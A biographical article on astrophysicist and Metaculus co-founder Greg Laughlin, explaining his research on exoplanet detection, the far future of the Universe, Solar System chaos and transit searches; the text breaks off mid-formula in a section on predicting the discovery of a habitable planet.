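# Greg Laughlin, astrophysicist and co-founder of Metaculus

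## Education, academic posts and honours

Gregory P. Laughlin is an American astrophysicist and a professor of astronomy at Yale University. He studies exoplanets (planets outside the Solar System), how planetary orbits change over time, and the far future of the Earth, the Galaxy and the Universe. In 2015, while teaching at the University of California, Santa Cruz, he founded the website Metaculus with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Its users give probabilities for future events, many of them in science and technology, and the site combines their answers into one forecast. It has collected more than a million predictions, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

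Laughlin remained an astronomer when he co-founded Metaculus, and his interest in prediction predated the site. In April 2014, a year and a half before the launch, Nautilus' *Ingenious* introduced him as someone who studied exoplanets, the extremely distant future and high-frequency trading, in which firms use automated systems to make many small trades and compete on speed. By then he had spent two decades in research posts and had also taken a post in finance.

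### Illinois, Santa Cruz and the disks around young stars

Laughlin earned a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Illinois. UC Santa Cruz lists it as a B.S., while UCO/Lick Observatory's *Dr. Gregory Laughlin*, a profile from his early years on the faculty, lists a B.A. He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in astronomy at Santa Cruz, completing the doctorate in 1994. His adviser was Peter Bodenheimer, a theorist of star and planet formation, and his thesis was on "the formation and evolution of protostellar disks", according to Academic Tree's *Gregory P. Laughlin*.

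A protostellar disk forms when a slowly rotating cloud of gas collapses under its own gravity to make a star. The cloud spins faster as it contracts, so much of the gas settles into a disk around the young star instead of falling straight to the centre. To move further inward, this gas has to pass some of its angular momentum (its quantity of rotation) to gas further out. If the disk is heavy enough, its own gravity produces spiral waves that carry angular momentum outward. Laughlin still listed how such waves grow, and what stops them growing, among his research interests when he became an assistant professor.

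Planets form in the same disks. In one theory of giant planet formation, gravitational instability, part of a massive disk breaks up into clumps that shrink into planets if the gas cools fast enough. In *The Detection and Characterization of Extrasolar Planets*, a set of lecture slides from his Santa Cruz years, Laughlin traced that idea back to 1951 and the astronomer Gerard Kuiper.

When Laughlin received his doctorate in 1994, theories about planets could be tested only against the Solar System. According to American Scientist's *Gregory P. Laughlin*, this was just a year before astronomers discovered the first planet around another Sun-like star. That planet, 51 Pegasi b, has roughly half the mass of Jupiter and circles its star in a little over four days, at a small fraction of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Few theorists had expected a giant planet so close to its star.

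### How astronomers detect exoplanets

Astronomers detect most exoplanets by measuring their effect on their stars' light, because the planets are too faint and too close to a bright star for a telescope to pick out. Laughlin has worked with the two main methods for doing this.

The radial velocity method, which revealed 51 Pegasi b, works because a planet pulls on its star as strongly as the star pulls on the planet. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass, and the star's speed equals the planet's speed multiplied by the ratio of the planet's mass to the star's. Jupiter moves at about 13 kilometres per second and has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it makes the Sun move at about 12 metres per second, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters. The star's light shifts slightly towards the blue as the star approaches an observer and towards the red as it recedes. For Jupiter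 and the Sun, the change in wavelength is about four parts in a hundred million. The Earth makes the Sun move at only about 9 centimetres per second, less than a hundredth of the speed Jupiter causes.

An astronomer who measures this shift over many nights gets a curve that rises and falls once per orbit. The length of each cycle is the planet's year, and the height of the curve is used to calculate the planet's minimum mass. The method gives only a minimum because it detects only motion along the line of sight.

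A transit is the passage of a planet in front of its star, which dims the star slightly. The fraction of light lost is the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. A planet the size of Jupiter blocks about one per cent of the light of a star like the Sun, and one the size of the Earth blocks less than a hundredth of one per cent. A transit is visible only if the orbit is almost edge-on to the observer. The chance of that is around one in ten for a planet like 51 Pegasi b and about one in two hundred for one at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

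Astronomers can use a radial velocity curve to predict the hours in which a transit would occur if the orbit has the right tilt, so observers with modest telescopes know when to look. Laughlin coordinated Transitsearch, a network of observers who watched for these transits. When astronomers have both radial velocity and transit measurements, they can calculate the planet's density from its mass and radius, which gives a first idea of whether it is mostly rock or gas.

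Both methods involve looking for a small, regular signal in a long, noisy series of numbers. That skill is useful for other kinds of data too, and Laughlin applied it to financial markets well before he helped start Metaculus.

### From Tokyo to a chair at Santa Cruz

After his doctorate, Laughlin held several short research posts. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its Japanese counterpart, the JSPS, took him to the National Astronomical Observatory in Tokyo. He then worked at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley. He and Fred Adams, a theorist at Michigan, wrote a long 1997 paper on the future of the Universe and then a popular book, *The Five Ages of the Universe*. According to UCO/Lick Observatory, he was a planetary scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California, from 1999 to 2001.

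Laughlin remained connected with Ames after his job there ended. The NASA Astrobiology Institute funded teams of researchers spread across many universities, in successive rounds. NASA's *Gregory Laughlin* lists him on the Ames team in four of those rounds and on a University of Hawaii team in one, and gives projects for almost every year from 2004 to 2016. The topics range from disks and the origins of planetary systems to the detection of rocky planets around small, cool stars.

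Laughlin joined the Santa Cruz faculty in 2001, when astronomers knew of about seventy exoplanets. A profile from that time describes him as a theorist who ran numerical simulations and was interested in disks, stellar evolution, the orbits of the new planets and the very long-term future. It also mentions his search, with Debra Fischer and Geoff Marcy of Berkeley, for planets around stars rich in heavy elements. He became a full professor in 2007. He also taught astrobiology in the university's Department of Earth and Planetary Sciences.

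Laughlin's work became more observational as the decade went on, largely through two colleagues. Steven Vogt, an astronomer at Santa Cruz who designs spectrographs for radial velocity measurements, led a planet search there that received about $1.26 million from the NSF between 2009 and 2014, according to Grantome. Paul Butler of the Carnegie Institution, a pioneer of the radial velocity method, was the other partner in what the group called the Lick-Carnegie survey. Stefano Meschiari, a graduate student of Laughlin's who finished in 2012, was the lead author of the Systemic project's software, which let professionals and amateurs fit planetary orbits to measurements.

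Laughlin seems to keep collaborators for a long time. In 2009, fifteen years after his thesis, he was still publishing with Bodenheimer. Their paper that year with Konstantin Batygin, now a theorist of planetary orbits at the California Institute of Technology, showed how to infer a transiting planet's interior structure from its orbit in a system with more than one planet. Adams and Batygin were both his co-authors on a 2020 paper.

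Laughlin also chaired the astronomy department, probably between November 2010 and November 2016. KCRW, a radio station in southern California, introduced him as chair but gave no dates. UC Santa Cruz still described him only as a professor in November 2010, and its *New faculty rejuvenate Department of Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2016) names Enrico Ramirez-Ruiz as chair that November.

Outside the university, Laughlin was chief scientist at OKLO Financial LLC. According to UCO/Lick Observatory's account of his career, he had been actively interested for fifteen years in quantitative finance and in applying modern data analysis to streams of market data. The account also describes his belief that computational astrophysics and numerical finance have much to offer each other, which he was exploring at OKLO Financial. It dates from his Santa Cruz years, so it is not evidence that he still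 holds the position.

### Honours

In 2004 Laughlin received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a research grant given to junior faculty based on their proposals for both research and teaching. NSF's *Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) Program* describes the aim as "a firm foundation for a lifetime of integrated contributions to research and education". In his slides, Laughlin credits the CAREER programme and a NASA programme for planning telescopes that could find Earth-like planets with funding the work on detecting and characterising exoplanets.

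In November 2010 Laughlin gave a Halliday Lecture, part of a series of free public talks supported by donors to Santa Cruz astronomy to help more people learn about and enjoy the subject. An invitation to give one recognises a good speaker on a topic of wide interest. His talk, "The Search for Other Earths", at the Rio Theatre in Santa Cruz, covered the search for potentially habitable planets around the stars nearest the Sun and the instruments for that search, including the new Automated Planet Finder at Lick Observatory and NASA's Kepler space telescope. In announcing the talk, the university also recommended his blog, Systemic, for its regular commentary on new planets.

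### Yale, and the posts of 2026

Laughlin moved to Yale in 2016, according to Academic Tree and an article by the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota about its former student Sarah Millholland, whom he asked to come with him for her doctorate. NASA lists one project for 2016 under his Santa Cruz affiliation, which fits a move during the year. Jennifer Burt, the last of his Santa Cruz doctoral students listed on Academic Tree, also finished in 2016 and took up a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

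At Yale he has continued to study planets and small bodies. He and Millholland studied how the tilt of a planet's axis can shape the layout of a planetary system. He has written several papers with Darryl Seligman about 'Oumuamua, the first object from another planetary system that astronomers saw pass through our own. In a 2020 paper, they argued that it was made of frozen hydrogen. He has also written about exoplanets and 'Oumuamua for general readers in Scientific American.

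In 2017 he was a faculty adviser for the 51 Pegasi b Fellowship, which supports young researchers in planetary astronomy and is named after the planet discovered in 1995. This was a service role, though it shows that the field trusted him with young researchers. When Rachael Roettenbacher, who studies the surfaces of stars, later won a fellowship, Rodriguez quoted Laughlin on the importance of her work in *Rachael Roettenbacher named 51 Pegasi b Fellow*. Laughlin said that planet-hunting space missions can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that a better understanding of stellar activity is critical to choosing the right technology for them. Dark spots and churning gas on a star can shift or dim its light much as a planet does, so an agency that misjudges them may build the wrong instrument.

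The Yale professorship is the only position he certainly holds in late 2026. *Greg Laughlin*, an entry in The Org's directory of companies and their staff, also lists him as a co-founder of Lucinetic who helped design its original product. This entry alone is weak evidence, and it is unclear how active he is at the firm.

Laughlin is a co-founder of Metaculus, and there is no sign that he runs any part of it now. EA Forum dates the founding to November 2015 and lists the three founders, but it swaps the fields of Laughlin and Aguirre. Laughlin is the astrophysicist and Aguirre the cosmologist. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Wainwright, the third founder, was the data scientist. Deger Turan, who previously led the AI Objectives Institute, became chief executive of Metaculus in 2024, according to the Federation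 of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

Laughlin writes about his work on Metaculus in the past tense. In a 2024 blog post, next to the one titled *connectome*, he recalled the summer of 2017, when the founders were struggling to keep the site going and he tried for about a week to write one new question a day. He and Aguirre later resolved one of these, on nuclear fusion, as a "yes" using what he called hair-splitting logic. Users disliked the decision, and Laughlin thought it was "the end of my career as a question-resolver". He continued to forecast on the site, and in 2021 entered a prediction far from the consensus on a question about expansionist alien civilisations.

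## Calculation and simulation of planetary orbits and the far future

Laughlin's theoretical papers usually start from what astronomers know about a star, a planetary system or the whole Universe, and use the laws of physics to work out its distant future or its past. Most of the forecasts are too far ahead for anyone to check, so how far to trust them depends on how firmly experiments support the physics and how quickly small initial errors grow.

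### Five eras of the Universe

The most ambitious of these forecasts is the 1997 paper *A Dying Universe*, by Adams and Laughlin. It grew out of a course at the University of Michigan in early 1996, part of a theme semester called "Death, Extinction, and the Future of Humanity", for which Adams covered the death of the Universe. Adams recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *An astrophysicist looks a few trillion years down the road* that he and Laughlin kept going because few people had worked on the subject since a handful of papers in the 1960s and 1970s. They presented their results at a press conference during a meeting of the American Astronomical Society in January 1997, and retold them for general readers in *The Five Ages of the Universe* (1999). *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography of research on the far future of the Universe, lists the 1997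 paper as "seminal".

The events in the paper lie so far apart that ordinary dates are impractical, so Adams and Laughlin used a logarithmic time scale. The *n*th cosmological decade begins 10^*n* years after the Big Bang. The Universe is about 13.8 billion, or 10^10.14, years old, so we live just after the start of the tenth decade. Each decade is ten times as long as the one before. The tenth lasts 90 billion years, more than six times the present age of the Universe.

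| Era | Cosmological decades | Main contents or source of energy | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation-dominated | before 4 | Light and other radiation | Expansion weakens radiation faster than it thins out matter |
| Stelliferous | 6 to 14 | Ordinary stars | Gas for new stars runs out and the smallest stars burn out |
| Degenerate | 15 to 37 | Dead stars, and objects too small to become stars | Protons decay |
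| Black Hole | 38 to 100 | Black holes | Black holes evaporate |
| Dark | after 100 | Thinly spread light, neutrinos, electrons and positrons | No known process |

In his slides for *The Big Picture* (2013), Adams called the first era Primordial and extended it to decade 6, leaving no gap before the era of stars.

The end of the Stelliferous Era depends on how long the smallest stars burn, which Laughlin calculated with Bodenheimer and Adams in a companion paper. A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel supply divided by the rate at which it burns that fuel. The smallest star that can burn hydrogen has about 8 per cent of the Sun's mass but starts with only a ten-thousandth of the Sun's brightness, so its fuel lasts about 800 times as long, which is about 8 trillion years compared with the Sun's 10 billion.

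The full calculation has to allow for two more effects. In stars below about a quarter of the Sun's mass, hot gas circulates throughout the star. Such a star lives longer because it can burn nearly all its hydrogen, while the Sun can burn only the hydrogen near its centre. The small star also becomes about ten times brighter as it ages, which shortens its life. Laughlin and his colleagues found that after about 11 trillion years the star is 90 per cent helium. It then contracts and cools into a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, without swelling into a red giant as the Sun will. About 80 per cent of all stars that have ever formed have barely begun to age.

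Some stars will still form in the Degenerate Era, when brown dwarfs, which are too light to burn hydrogen, occasionally collide and merge into an object heavy enough to burn it. Chance encounters between stars will throw most of them out of the Galaxy by about decade 19, leaving 1 to 10 per cent of its mass in the central black hole. White dwarfs will glow very faintly as their protons decay, until nothing is left of them. Black holes will outlast them but slowly lose mass by giving off Hawking radiation, a faint glow predicted by quantum theory. A black hole with the mass of a star will disappear at about decade 65, and the largest will last until about decade 100.

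### How firm the dates are

The stellar lifetimes are the best-supported part of the timetable because they come from the same nuclear and gas physics that astronomers test on stars of many masses and ages, though the Universe is too young for anyone to have seen a very small star grow old. For the later eras, Adams and Laughlin had to assume that the laws of physics stay constant for up to 10^100 years, which they called an "article of faith".

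Proton decay is a much less certain assumption. Theories that unify the forces of particle physics predict it, but nobody has observed it. Experiments in the 1990s had shown only that a proton's average life is longer than about 10^32 years. The theories allowed anything up to about 10^49 years for the simplest kind of decay, and Adams and Laughlin took 10^37 as a representative value. If protons decay only by more complicated routes, white dwarfs could survive for between 10^100 and 10^200 years. Black holes with the mass of a star would then disappear before white dwarfs did, and the Degenerate Era would not end before the Black Hole Era began. Black hole evaporation has a stronger theoretical basis than proton decay, but nobody has observed it either.

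In 1998, a year after the paper appeared, two teams of astronomers discovered that the expansion of the Universe is accelerating. The unknown cause is called dark energy. Adams and Laughlin had allowed for something similar, vacuum energy, which belongs to empty space and does not thin out as space expands. They calculated that even a tiny amount would eventually make the expansion accelerate. If its density were 10^-40 of that of matter today, the acceleration would start at decade 30. If it were a sizeable share of the total, the acceleration would start almost at once. The second case applies, because dark energy turned out to be more than twice as plentiful as matter.

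This settled a question that the paper had left open. Adams later wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Into the Dark*, that each cluster of galaxies becomes an "island universe", cut off from the others. The discovery also removed a possible source of energy for the Dark Era. In a universe whose expansion kept slowing, ever larger regions of matter could come into contact and collapse into new black holes, which would supply energy indefinitely. With accelerating expansion, any one region has only a finite supply of energy. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives a related example of a revised theoretical limit. The physicist Freeman Dyson had calculated that life in an ever-expanding universe could process an unlimited amount of information, but after 1998 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that the amount is finite.

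The dates for burning stars, decaying protons and evaporating black holes hardly changed, because those processes happen inside single objects and do not depend on how fast distant galaxies recede.

### Chaos and the future of the planets

Gravity between the planets is much better understood than proton decay, but it is harder to use for long forecasts. In *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008), Batygin and Laughlin began with an orbital integration, a step-by-step computer calculation of how bodies move under their mutual gravity. It covered the Sun and its eight planets for 20 billion years in eight-day steps. The orbits varied slightly, and no planet came close to another.

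They did not conclude that the Solar System is stable, because its motion is chaotic: two almost identical starting points lead to very different futures. The gap between them grows as

s = s₀ e^(t/T)

where s₀ is the gap at the start, t is the time that has passed and T is the Lyapunov time, in which the gap grows about 2.7 times. For the Earth, Batygin and Laughlin measured a Lyapunov time of 4.8 million years. At that rate an error of 150 metres in the Earth's position grows a billionfold in 100 million years, to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The formula holds only while the gap is small, but by then the calculation cannot show where the Earth is on its orbit. A run over billions of years is therefore just one possible future out of an enormous number.

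Jacques Laskar of the Paris Observatory realized in 1994 that if many slightly different simulations are equally plausible, a researcher can look for dangerous outcomes by repeatedly choosing the most dangerous run and branching from it. Laskar used equations that average out the planets' motion around their orbits. Batygin and Laughlin repeated the search with the full equations of gravity to find out whether the danger was real or a result of the averaging.

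They simulated the planets' orbits for 500 million years and then made five versions, shifting the Earth by 150 metres in four of them. They ran each version for up to another 500 million years, kept the one in which Mercury's orbit became most eccentric, or stretched out from a circle, and branched again from that moment. A shift of 150 metres that far ahead corresponds to a difference of about 10^-42 metres today, so no measurement could ever rule out any of these versions.

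In the first search, Mercury was lost after only three rounds. As its orbit stretched, it disturbed the other inner planets, and Mars was thrown out of the Solar System after 822 million simulated years. Mercury hit Venus at 862 million years. In a second search, with shifts of 15 metres, Mercury fell into the Sun after 1.261 billion years.

A resonance with Jupiter stretched Mercury's orbit. A planet's oval orbit slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves around the Sun. In this model, Mercury's orbit turns by about 5.4 arcseconds a year and Jupiter's by about 4.2 (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In the run that ended with Mercury colliding with Venus, Mercury's rate fell until it nearly matched Jupiter's. Small tugs that normally cancel out then kept adding up. Much of Jupiter's effect on Mercury came through Venus, whose orbit also responds to Jupiter. Batygin and Laughlin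 repeated the critical stretch with much shorter time steps, with a different algorithm and with Mercury slightly displaced. Mercury's orbit stretched in the same way each time, so a computing error probably wasn't the cause.

Their model left out general relativity, which makes Mercury's orbit turn by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year. This widens the gap between Mercury's rate of turning and Jupiter's from about 1.16 to 1.59 arcseconds a year. When Batygin and Laughlin added the effect to the simulation just before the disaster, Mercury avoided it. They expected relativity to help Mercury survive longer but could not tell by how much.

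Their search could not give a probability either, because it picked the worst case at every round. It showed only that a collision was possible. In Croswell's *Will Mercury Hit Earth Someday?* (2008), Laughlin said, "The solar system isn't as stable as we'd thought." Laskar independently reached the same basic result that spring and estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance that Mercury's orbit would become dangerously stretched within 5 billion years.

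A year later Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau stopped searching for bad cases and made a far better estimate. They ran 2,501 simulations, each covering 5 billion years, that differed only in the size of Mercury's orbit, according to Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy*. IMCCE, the Paris institute where they worked, notes that their model included relativity and the Moon. The project took 8 million hours of processor time, and Mercury hit the Sun or Venus in about 1 per cent of the simulations, according to the American Physical Society (2023). Because nobody had picked out the dangerous runs, that share estimates the real probability. One per cent of 2,501 is about 25 runs, enough to estimate the probability to within a few tenths of a percentage point if the model is right.

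Chaos therefore makes it impossible to forecast where Mercury will be in the far future, but we can still estimate the probabilities of its possible orbits. The outer planets' orbits look much more stable. Batygin and Laughlin ran the same search on Uranus over 24 billion simulated years, and its orbit stayed almost circular.

### Did Jupiter clear the inner Solar System?

In *Jupiter's Decisive Role in the Inner Solar System's Early Evolution* (2015), Batygin and Laughlin argued that the Sun once had planets heavier than the Earth on close orbits, and that Jupiter caused their destruction. About half of nearby Sun-like stars have at least one such planet, which takes between days and a few months to complete an orbit. Many of these are super-Earths, planets a few times as heavy as the Earth. The Sun now has none, and nothing orbits inside Mercury's path.

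They built on an existing theory, the Grand Tack, in which the young Jupiter drifted inward through the disk of gas around the Sun. It got to about 1.5 times the Earth's present distance from the Sun, until Saturn caught up and their combined effect on the gas sent both planets back out. Other researchers had proposed this to explain why Mars is so small. Batygin and Laughlin asked what it would have done to everything closer in:

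1. As Jupiter moved inward, its gravity swept up planetesimals, the rocky bodies from which planets form, and carried them along. These bodies, typically about 100 kilometres in size, added up to between 10 and 20 times the Earth's mass.
2. Jupiter's pull also stretched their orbits, so that they crossed the paths of other planetesimals and smashed into them. The fragments hit one another in turn and became smaller and smaller.
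3. Once the pieces were less than about a kilometre across, the drag of the gas made them spiral quickly towards the Sun.
4. When the debris reached the super-Earths, it locked into resonance with them and pushed them inward until they fell into the Sun.
5. The Earth and its neighbours formed later from the material left behind. There was little of it and the gas had gone, so these planets are small and have thin atmospheres.

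The evidence for these steps is uneven. Batygin and Laughlin simulated the sweeping and the final push, using a copy of Kepler-11, a system with at least six closely packed planets, as a stand-in for the lost planets. For the collisions, they estimated whether the impacts had enough energy to shatter rock. They did not simulate Jupiter's return journey. They inferred that the solar system once had super-Earths from how common such planets are around other stars.

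The main objection is to this last point. According to *Formation of Terrestrial Planets* (2018), a review of the field, super-Earths that had formed here "should still be here", and there is "no compelling evidence" that they ever did. Jupiter may have kept the inner planets small in a simpler way, by blocking solid material that would otherwise have drifted inward. *Solar System Physics for Exoplanet Research* (2020) also includes one of the alternatives to the Grand Tack itself, in which Mars is small because of the way planets grow from pebbles and Jupiter did not need to come so close.

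Ten years later, the idea is still one of several candidates. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) lists it as a possible explanation for the missing super-Earths, but criticises it because it "requires fine-tuning", since Jupiter has to stop and turn round at the right place. The 2015 paper did make testable predictions, including that stars with several close-in planets should seldom have a giant planet further out, and that most planets with the Earth's mass should be rich in water and gases, and uninhabitable.

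### A proposal to move the Earth

In 2001 Laughlin, Adams and Donald Korycansky, a planetary scientist at Santa Cruz, considered how a civilisation might change a planet's orbit. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years. They proposed repeatedly steering a large asteroid or comet past the Earth. At each pass the object's gravity would pull the Earth forward slightly and widen its orbit. The object would then swing past Jupiter to regain the energy it had lost. A body of about 10^19 kilograms would need to pass once every 6,000 years or so, or about 170,000 times in a billion years.

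The mechanics are sound, since space probes gain speed from planets in the same way, but a single mistake could bring the object down on the Earth. The press made the idea sound much more urgent than it was. In June 2001, *The Observer* ran the story under the headline "Nasa aims to move Earth" and presented the idea as an answer to global warming, which unfolds over decades rather than a billion years.

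### Interstellar objects and the limits of computation

Laughlin's more recent theoretical work has included objects from other planetary systems. In 2018 he and Seligman wrote about fast missions that could catch up with objects like 'Oumuamua. Such a mission could test ideas like their later suggestion that 'Oumuamua was made of frozen hydrogen, which would explain why it sped up slightly as it left, with no visible tail of gas. That suggestion is far from settled, and Seligman has since worked with the chemist Jennifer Bergner on a different explanation, described in Centauri Dreams' *A New Explanation for ‘Oumuamua’s Acceleration*.

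He has also returned to the far future by asking how much computing the Universe allows. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures, so the ideal giant computer would be cold and have a powerful source of energy. Laughlin, Adams and colleagues proposed in 2021 that dying stars could provide both. Late in life, a star like the Sun swells and blows off a wind in which carbon-rich dust forms. A civilisation could turn that dust into computing devices that run on the star's light as they drift outward. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) explains that the team called the result a black cloud, after Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel about an intelligent cloud of gas and dust.

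Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) puts the cloud's mass at roughly that of the Earth and its temperature between 150 and 200 kelvin, or about -120 to -70 °C. The cloud could handle at most 3 × 10^50 bits per second, though sending signals across it would slow it down. Because the wind keeps carrying the devices away, the whole structure would need rebuilding about every 300 years. The estimate covers physical limits and does not address whether anyone could build the cloud.

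Laughlin returned to this subject in a blog post, *the singularity*, written in 2025 or later. He used OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, for part of the discussion, and estimated that producing its answer took about 10^17 bit operations. He also revived the oklo, a unit he had invented about a decade earlier, which he admitted had "gained zero traction in any community". One oklo is one bit operation per second for each gram of a system's mass, and Laughlin thinks a planet becomes interesting when it exceeds one oklo. For the Earth, that is about 6 × 10^27 operations per second, and he counts the chemistry of living things towards the total. The black cloud would run at about 5 × 10^22 oklos at its maximum rate.

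## Observing planets, forecasting a discovery and timing markets

Laughlin used data to make forecasts that people could check within days or a few years, unlike his forecasts for stars and orbits in the far future. Some were times for amateur astronomers to observe a star, and one was a date for the discovery of an Earth-like planet.

### Transitsearch

Transitsearch, Laughlin's network of observers with small telescopes, began in 2002. Ground-based surveys that monitor thousands of stars miss most planets with orbits longer than about five days, because these planets transit infrequently. Transitsearch watched only stars with known planets, during the windows when a transit could occur, which were predicted from the stars' radial velocities. Daylight or clouds may prevent observation from any one place during a window, so the project needed observers around the world.

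Seagroves, Harker and colleagues, in *Detection of Intermediate-Period Transiting Planets with a Network of Small Telescopes*, set out the plan in 2003, with Laughlin as a co-author. To show that amateur equipment was good enough, they put a commercial camera on an 8-inch telescope in Fremont, California, and recorded a transit of a planet already known to dim its star. They also added up the odds. For a circular orbit, the chance of a transit is about

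P = 0.0045 × R / a

where R is the star's radius compared with the Sun's, and a is the planet's distance from its star compared with the Earth's distance from the Sun. For the 27 known planets with orbits of 10 to 200 days, the chances added up to 0.72, or less than 3 per cent each. Any one target would probably disappoint, but a group that checked all 27 would have about an even chance of finding at least one transit.

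In his blog post *clouds* (2006), Laughlin told observers there was a 3.6 per cent chance of transits by GL 581 b, a planet at least 17 times as heavy as the Earth that circles a small red star every 5.366 days. Clouds over California had just spoiled one observing window, so he listed the next three and the best places to watch from: Japan and Australia on 2 April, Europe and South Africa on 8 April, and the Americas on 13 April. He called the odds "roulette wheel-like" and promised to mail a dollar to every registered user of the site if the planet transited.

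The search was worthwhile because it took few resources and a transit would have been very informative. Centauri Dreams' *Transit Window Soon to Open for GL 581* (2006) reported Laughlin's prediction of a 1.6 per cent dip in the star's light lasting 88 minutes. The depth would help show whether the planet was mostly water or mostly rock. Observers in Perth and San Diego saw no dip that April. López-Morales (2006), in *Limits to Transits of the Neptune-mass planet orbiting Gl 581*, then ruled out transits for most plausible compositions. Because the estimated chance of a transit was only 3.6 per cent, the failure to find one is almost no evidence about whether that estimate was right.

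*On the Search for Transits of the Planets Orbiting Gliese 876* (Shankland, Rivera and colleagues, 2006) reports a worldwide search for transits by two planets that pull strongly on each other. The team had to integrate the planets' orbits to predict when transits might occur, and again nobody saw one.

The network's main success was HD 17156 b, a planet with a 21-day orbit and a 13 per cent chance of transiting. Its discoverers had already covered about a quarter of the likely window without seeing anything. Barbieri, Alonso and colleagues (2007) describe in *HD 17156b* how Transitsearch observers watched the next window on the night of 9 September 2007. Two Italian amateurs, with telescopes 18 and 25 centimetres across, and a professional in the Canary Islands recorded a dip of about 0.6 per cent in the star's brightness. The dip lasted three hours, and its midpoint came within about an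 hour of the predicted time. Wind and clouds had spoiled parts of the data, but astronomers in California saw the planet transit again three weeks later.

HD 17156b was the only known transiting planet at the time with an orbit longer than six days. According to *Improved parameters for the transiting planet HD 17156b* (2007), it was the second planet that astronomers saw transit after announcing its radial velocity orbit. The 2003 plan had aimed to find just one such planet.

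### Systemic

Systemic asked the public to work out which planets could produce a given set of radial velocities. Laughlin, Meschiari and colleagues described the original plan in *systemic 001*. They created 100,000 imaginary stars, gave planets to some of them and simulated what a radial velocity survey would measure. Volunteers would look for the planets. Because the team knew the right answers, it could find out which kinds of planet such surveys tend to miss.

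The project's software, the Systemic Console, also included published measurements of real stars. Users chose a number of planets and adjusted their masses and orbits until the predicted curve matched the data. The Console scored each attempt with a standard measure of misfit:

χ² = (1 / (N − M)) × Σ [(measured velocity − predicted velocity) / σ]²

N is the number of measurements, M is the number of quantities the user can adjust, and σ is the uncertainty of each measurement. A score near 1 suggests a good fit. A much higher score means the model is missing something, and a much lower one usually means the model has so many adjustable quantities that it is fitting the noise.

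A model can fit the data closely even if the planetary system it describes would be unstable. Meschiari, Wolf and colleagues (2009), in *Systemic*, found this when they modelled HD 128311, a star with two giant planets, one of which takes about twice as long to orbit as the other. In the best-fitting model, the orbits became unstable within 1,000 years. The team generated 5,000 alternatives and chose the best one that stayed stable for 10,000 years. The data still could not show exactly how the two orbits were locked together, which would be a clue to how the planets reached them. In a test with simulated data, four precisely timed transits were enough to settle the question, while radial velocities alone would have required about 30 more years of observing.

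Systemic produced this free software and a public catalogue of orbital fits. Users could post their own fits and comment on other people's, and the software automatically tested each fit for stability. Meschiari and colleagues wrote that their results depended on the participants' work. Vogt and Butler, Laughlin's partners in the Lick-Carnegie survey, also co-wrote the paper, which included new measurements from the Keck telescope in Hawaii.

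### A planet that heats up in hours

Laughlin also used the predicted orbit of HD 80606 b, a gas giant about four times as heavy as Jupiter, to choose when to point a space telescope at it. Every 111 days the planet goes from about 127 million kilometres away from its star to just 4.5 million, where the starlight is nearly 830 times as strong, according to NASA.

Laughlin, Deming and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid heating of the atmosphere of an extrasolar planet*, reported observations of the planet's close approach to its star on 20 November 2007. They used NASA's Spitzer infrared telescope to measure the combined light of the star and planet at a wavelength of 8 micrometres for 30 hours, from 20 hours before the closest point to 10 hours after. During that time the planet passed behind the star, which let the team measure the star's light alone and subtract it from the total, as Astronomy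 Now explained. The planet's temperature rose from 800 to 1,500 kelvin (about 530 to 1,230 °C) in six hours, according to JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran Spitzer.

The speed of the change showed how quickly the atmosphere absorbs and loses heat. Most hot giant planets don't easily reveal this, because they are thought to keep the same side facing their star and so receive steady heating. *Direct Measure of Radiative and Dynamical Properties of an Exoplanet Atmosphere* (2016) used better methods and a longer Spitzer observation at 4.5 micrometres. It found a rise from below 500 to 1,400 kelvin and confirmed that the atmosphere responds within hours. The measured temperatures depend on wavelength, because different wavelengths come from different layers.

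Because the planet passes behind its star, it was also more likely to pass in front. According to *Photometric Detection of a Transit of HD 80606b* (2009), Laughlin and colleagues put the chance at 15 per cent, and he called on his blog for a worldwide watch in February 2009. The planet did transit. Astronomers in London reported it in *Detection of a transit by the planetary companion of HD 80606* (2009), and a French team recorded it from the Observatoire de Haute-Provence. Two planets with odds of 13 and 15 per cent transited, and a few with lower odds did not. These are too few cases to show whether the probabilities were accurate, though the probabilities are based on simple geometry.

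### When would astronomers find another Earth?

By 2010 many astronomers expected to find Earth-like planets soon. *Determining Habitability* (2010) predicted that the first planet with truly the same mass as the Earth would be found "within the next few years". *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet* (Arbesman and Laughlin, 2010) predicted the month of that discovery. Samuel Arbesman, then at Harvard, studied how scientific knowledge grows, and he and Laughlin treated the discovery as the next step in a trend.

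They gave each of 370 known planets a habitability score H between 0 and 1 by multiplying three other scores:

H = H_a × H_b × H_M

H_a and H_b score the temperature at two distances from the star, half the length and half the width of the planet's oval orbit. H_M scores the mass:

H_M = (1 + e^0.5)² / [(1 + e^(0.5 − x)) × (1 + e^(0.5 + x))]

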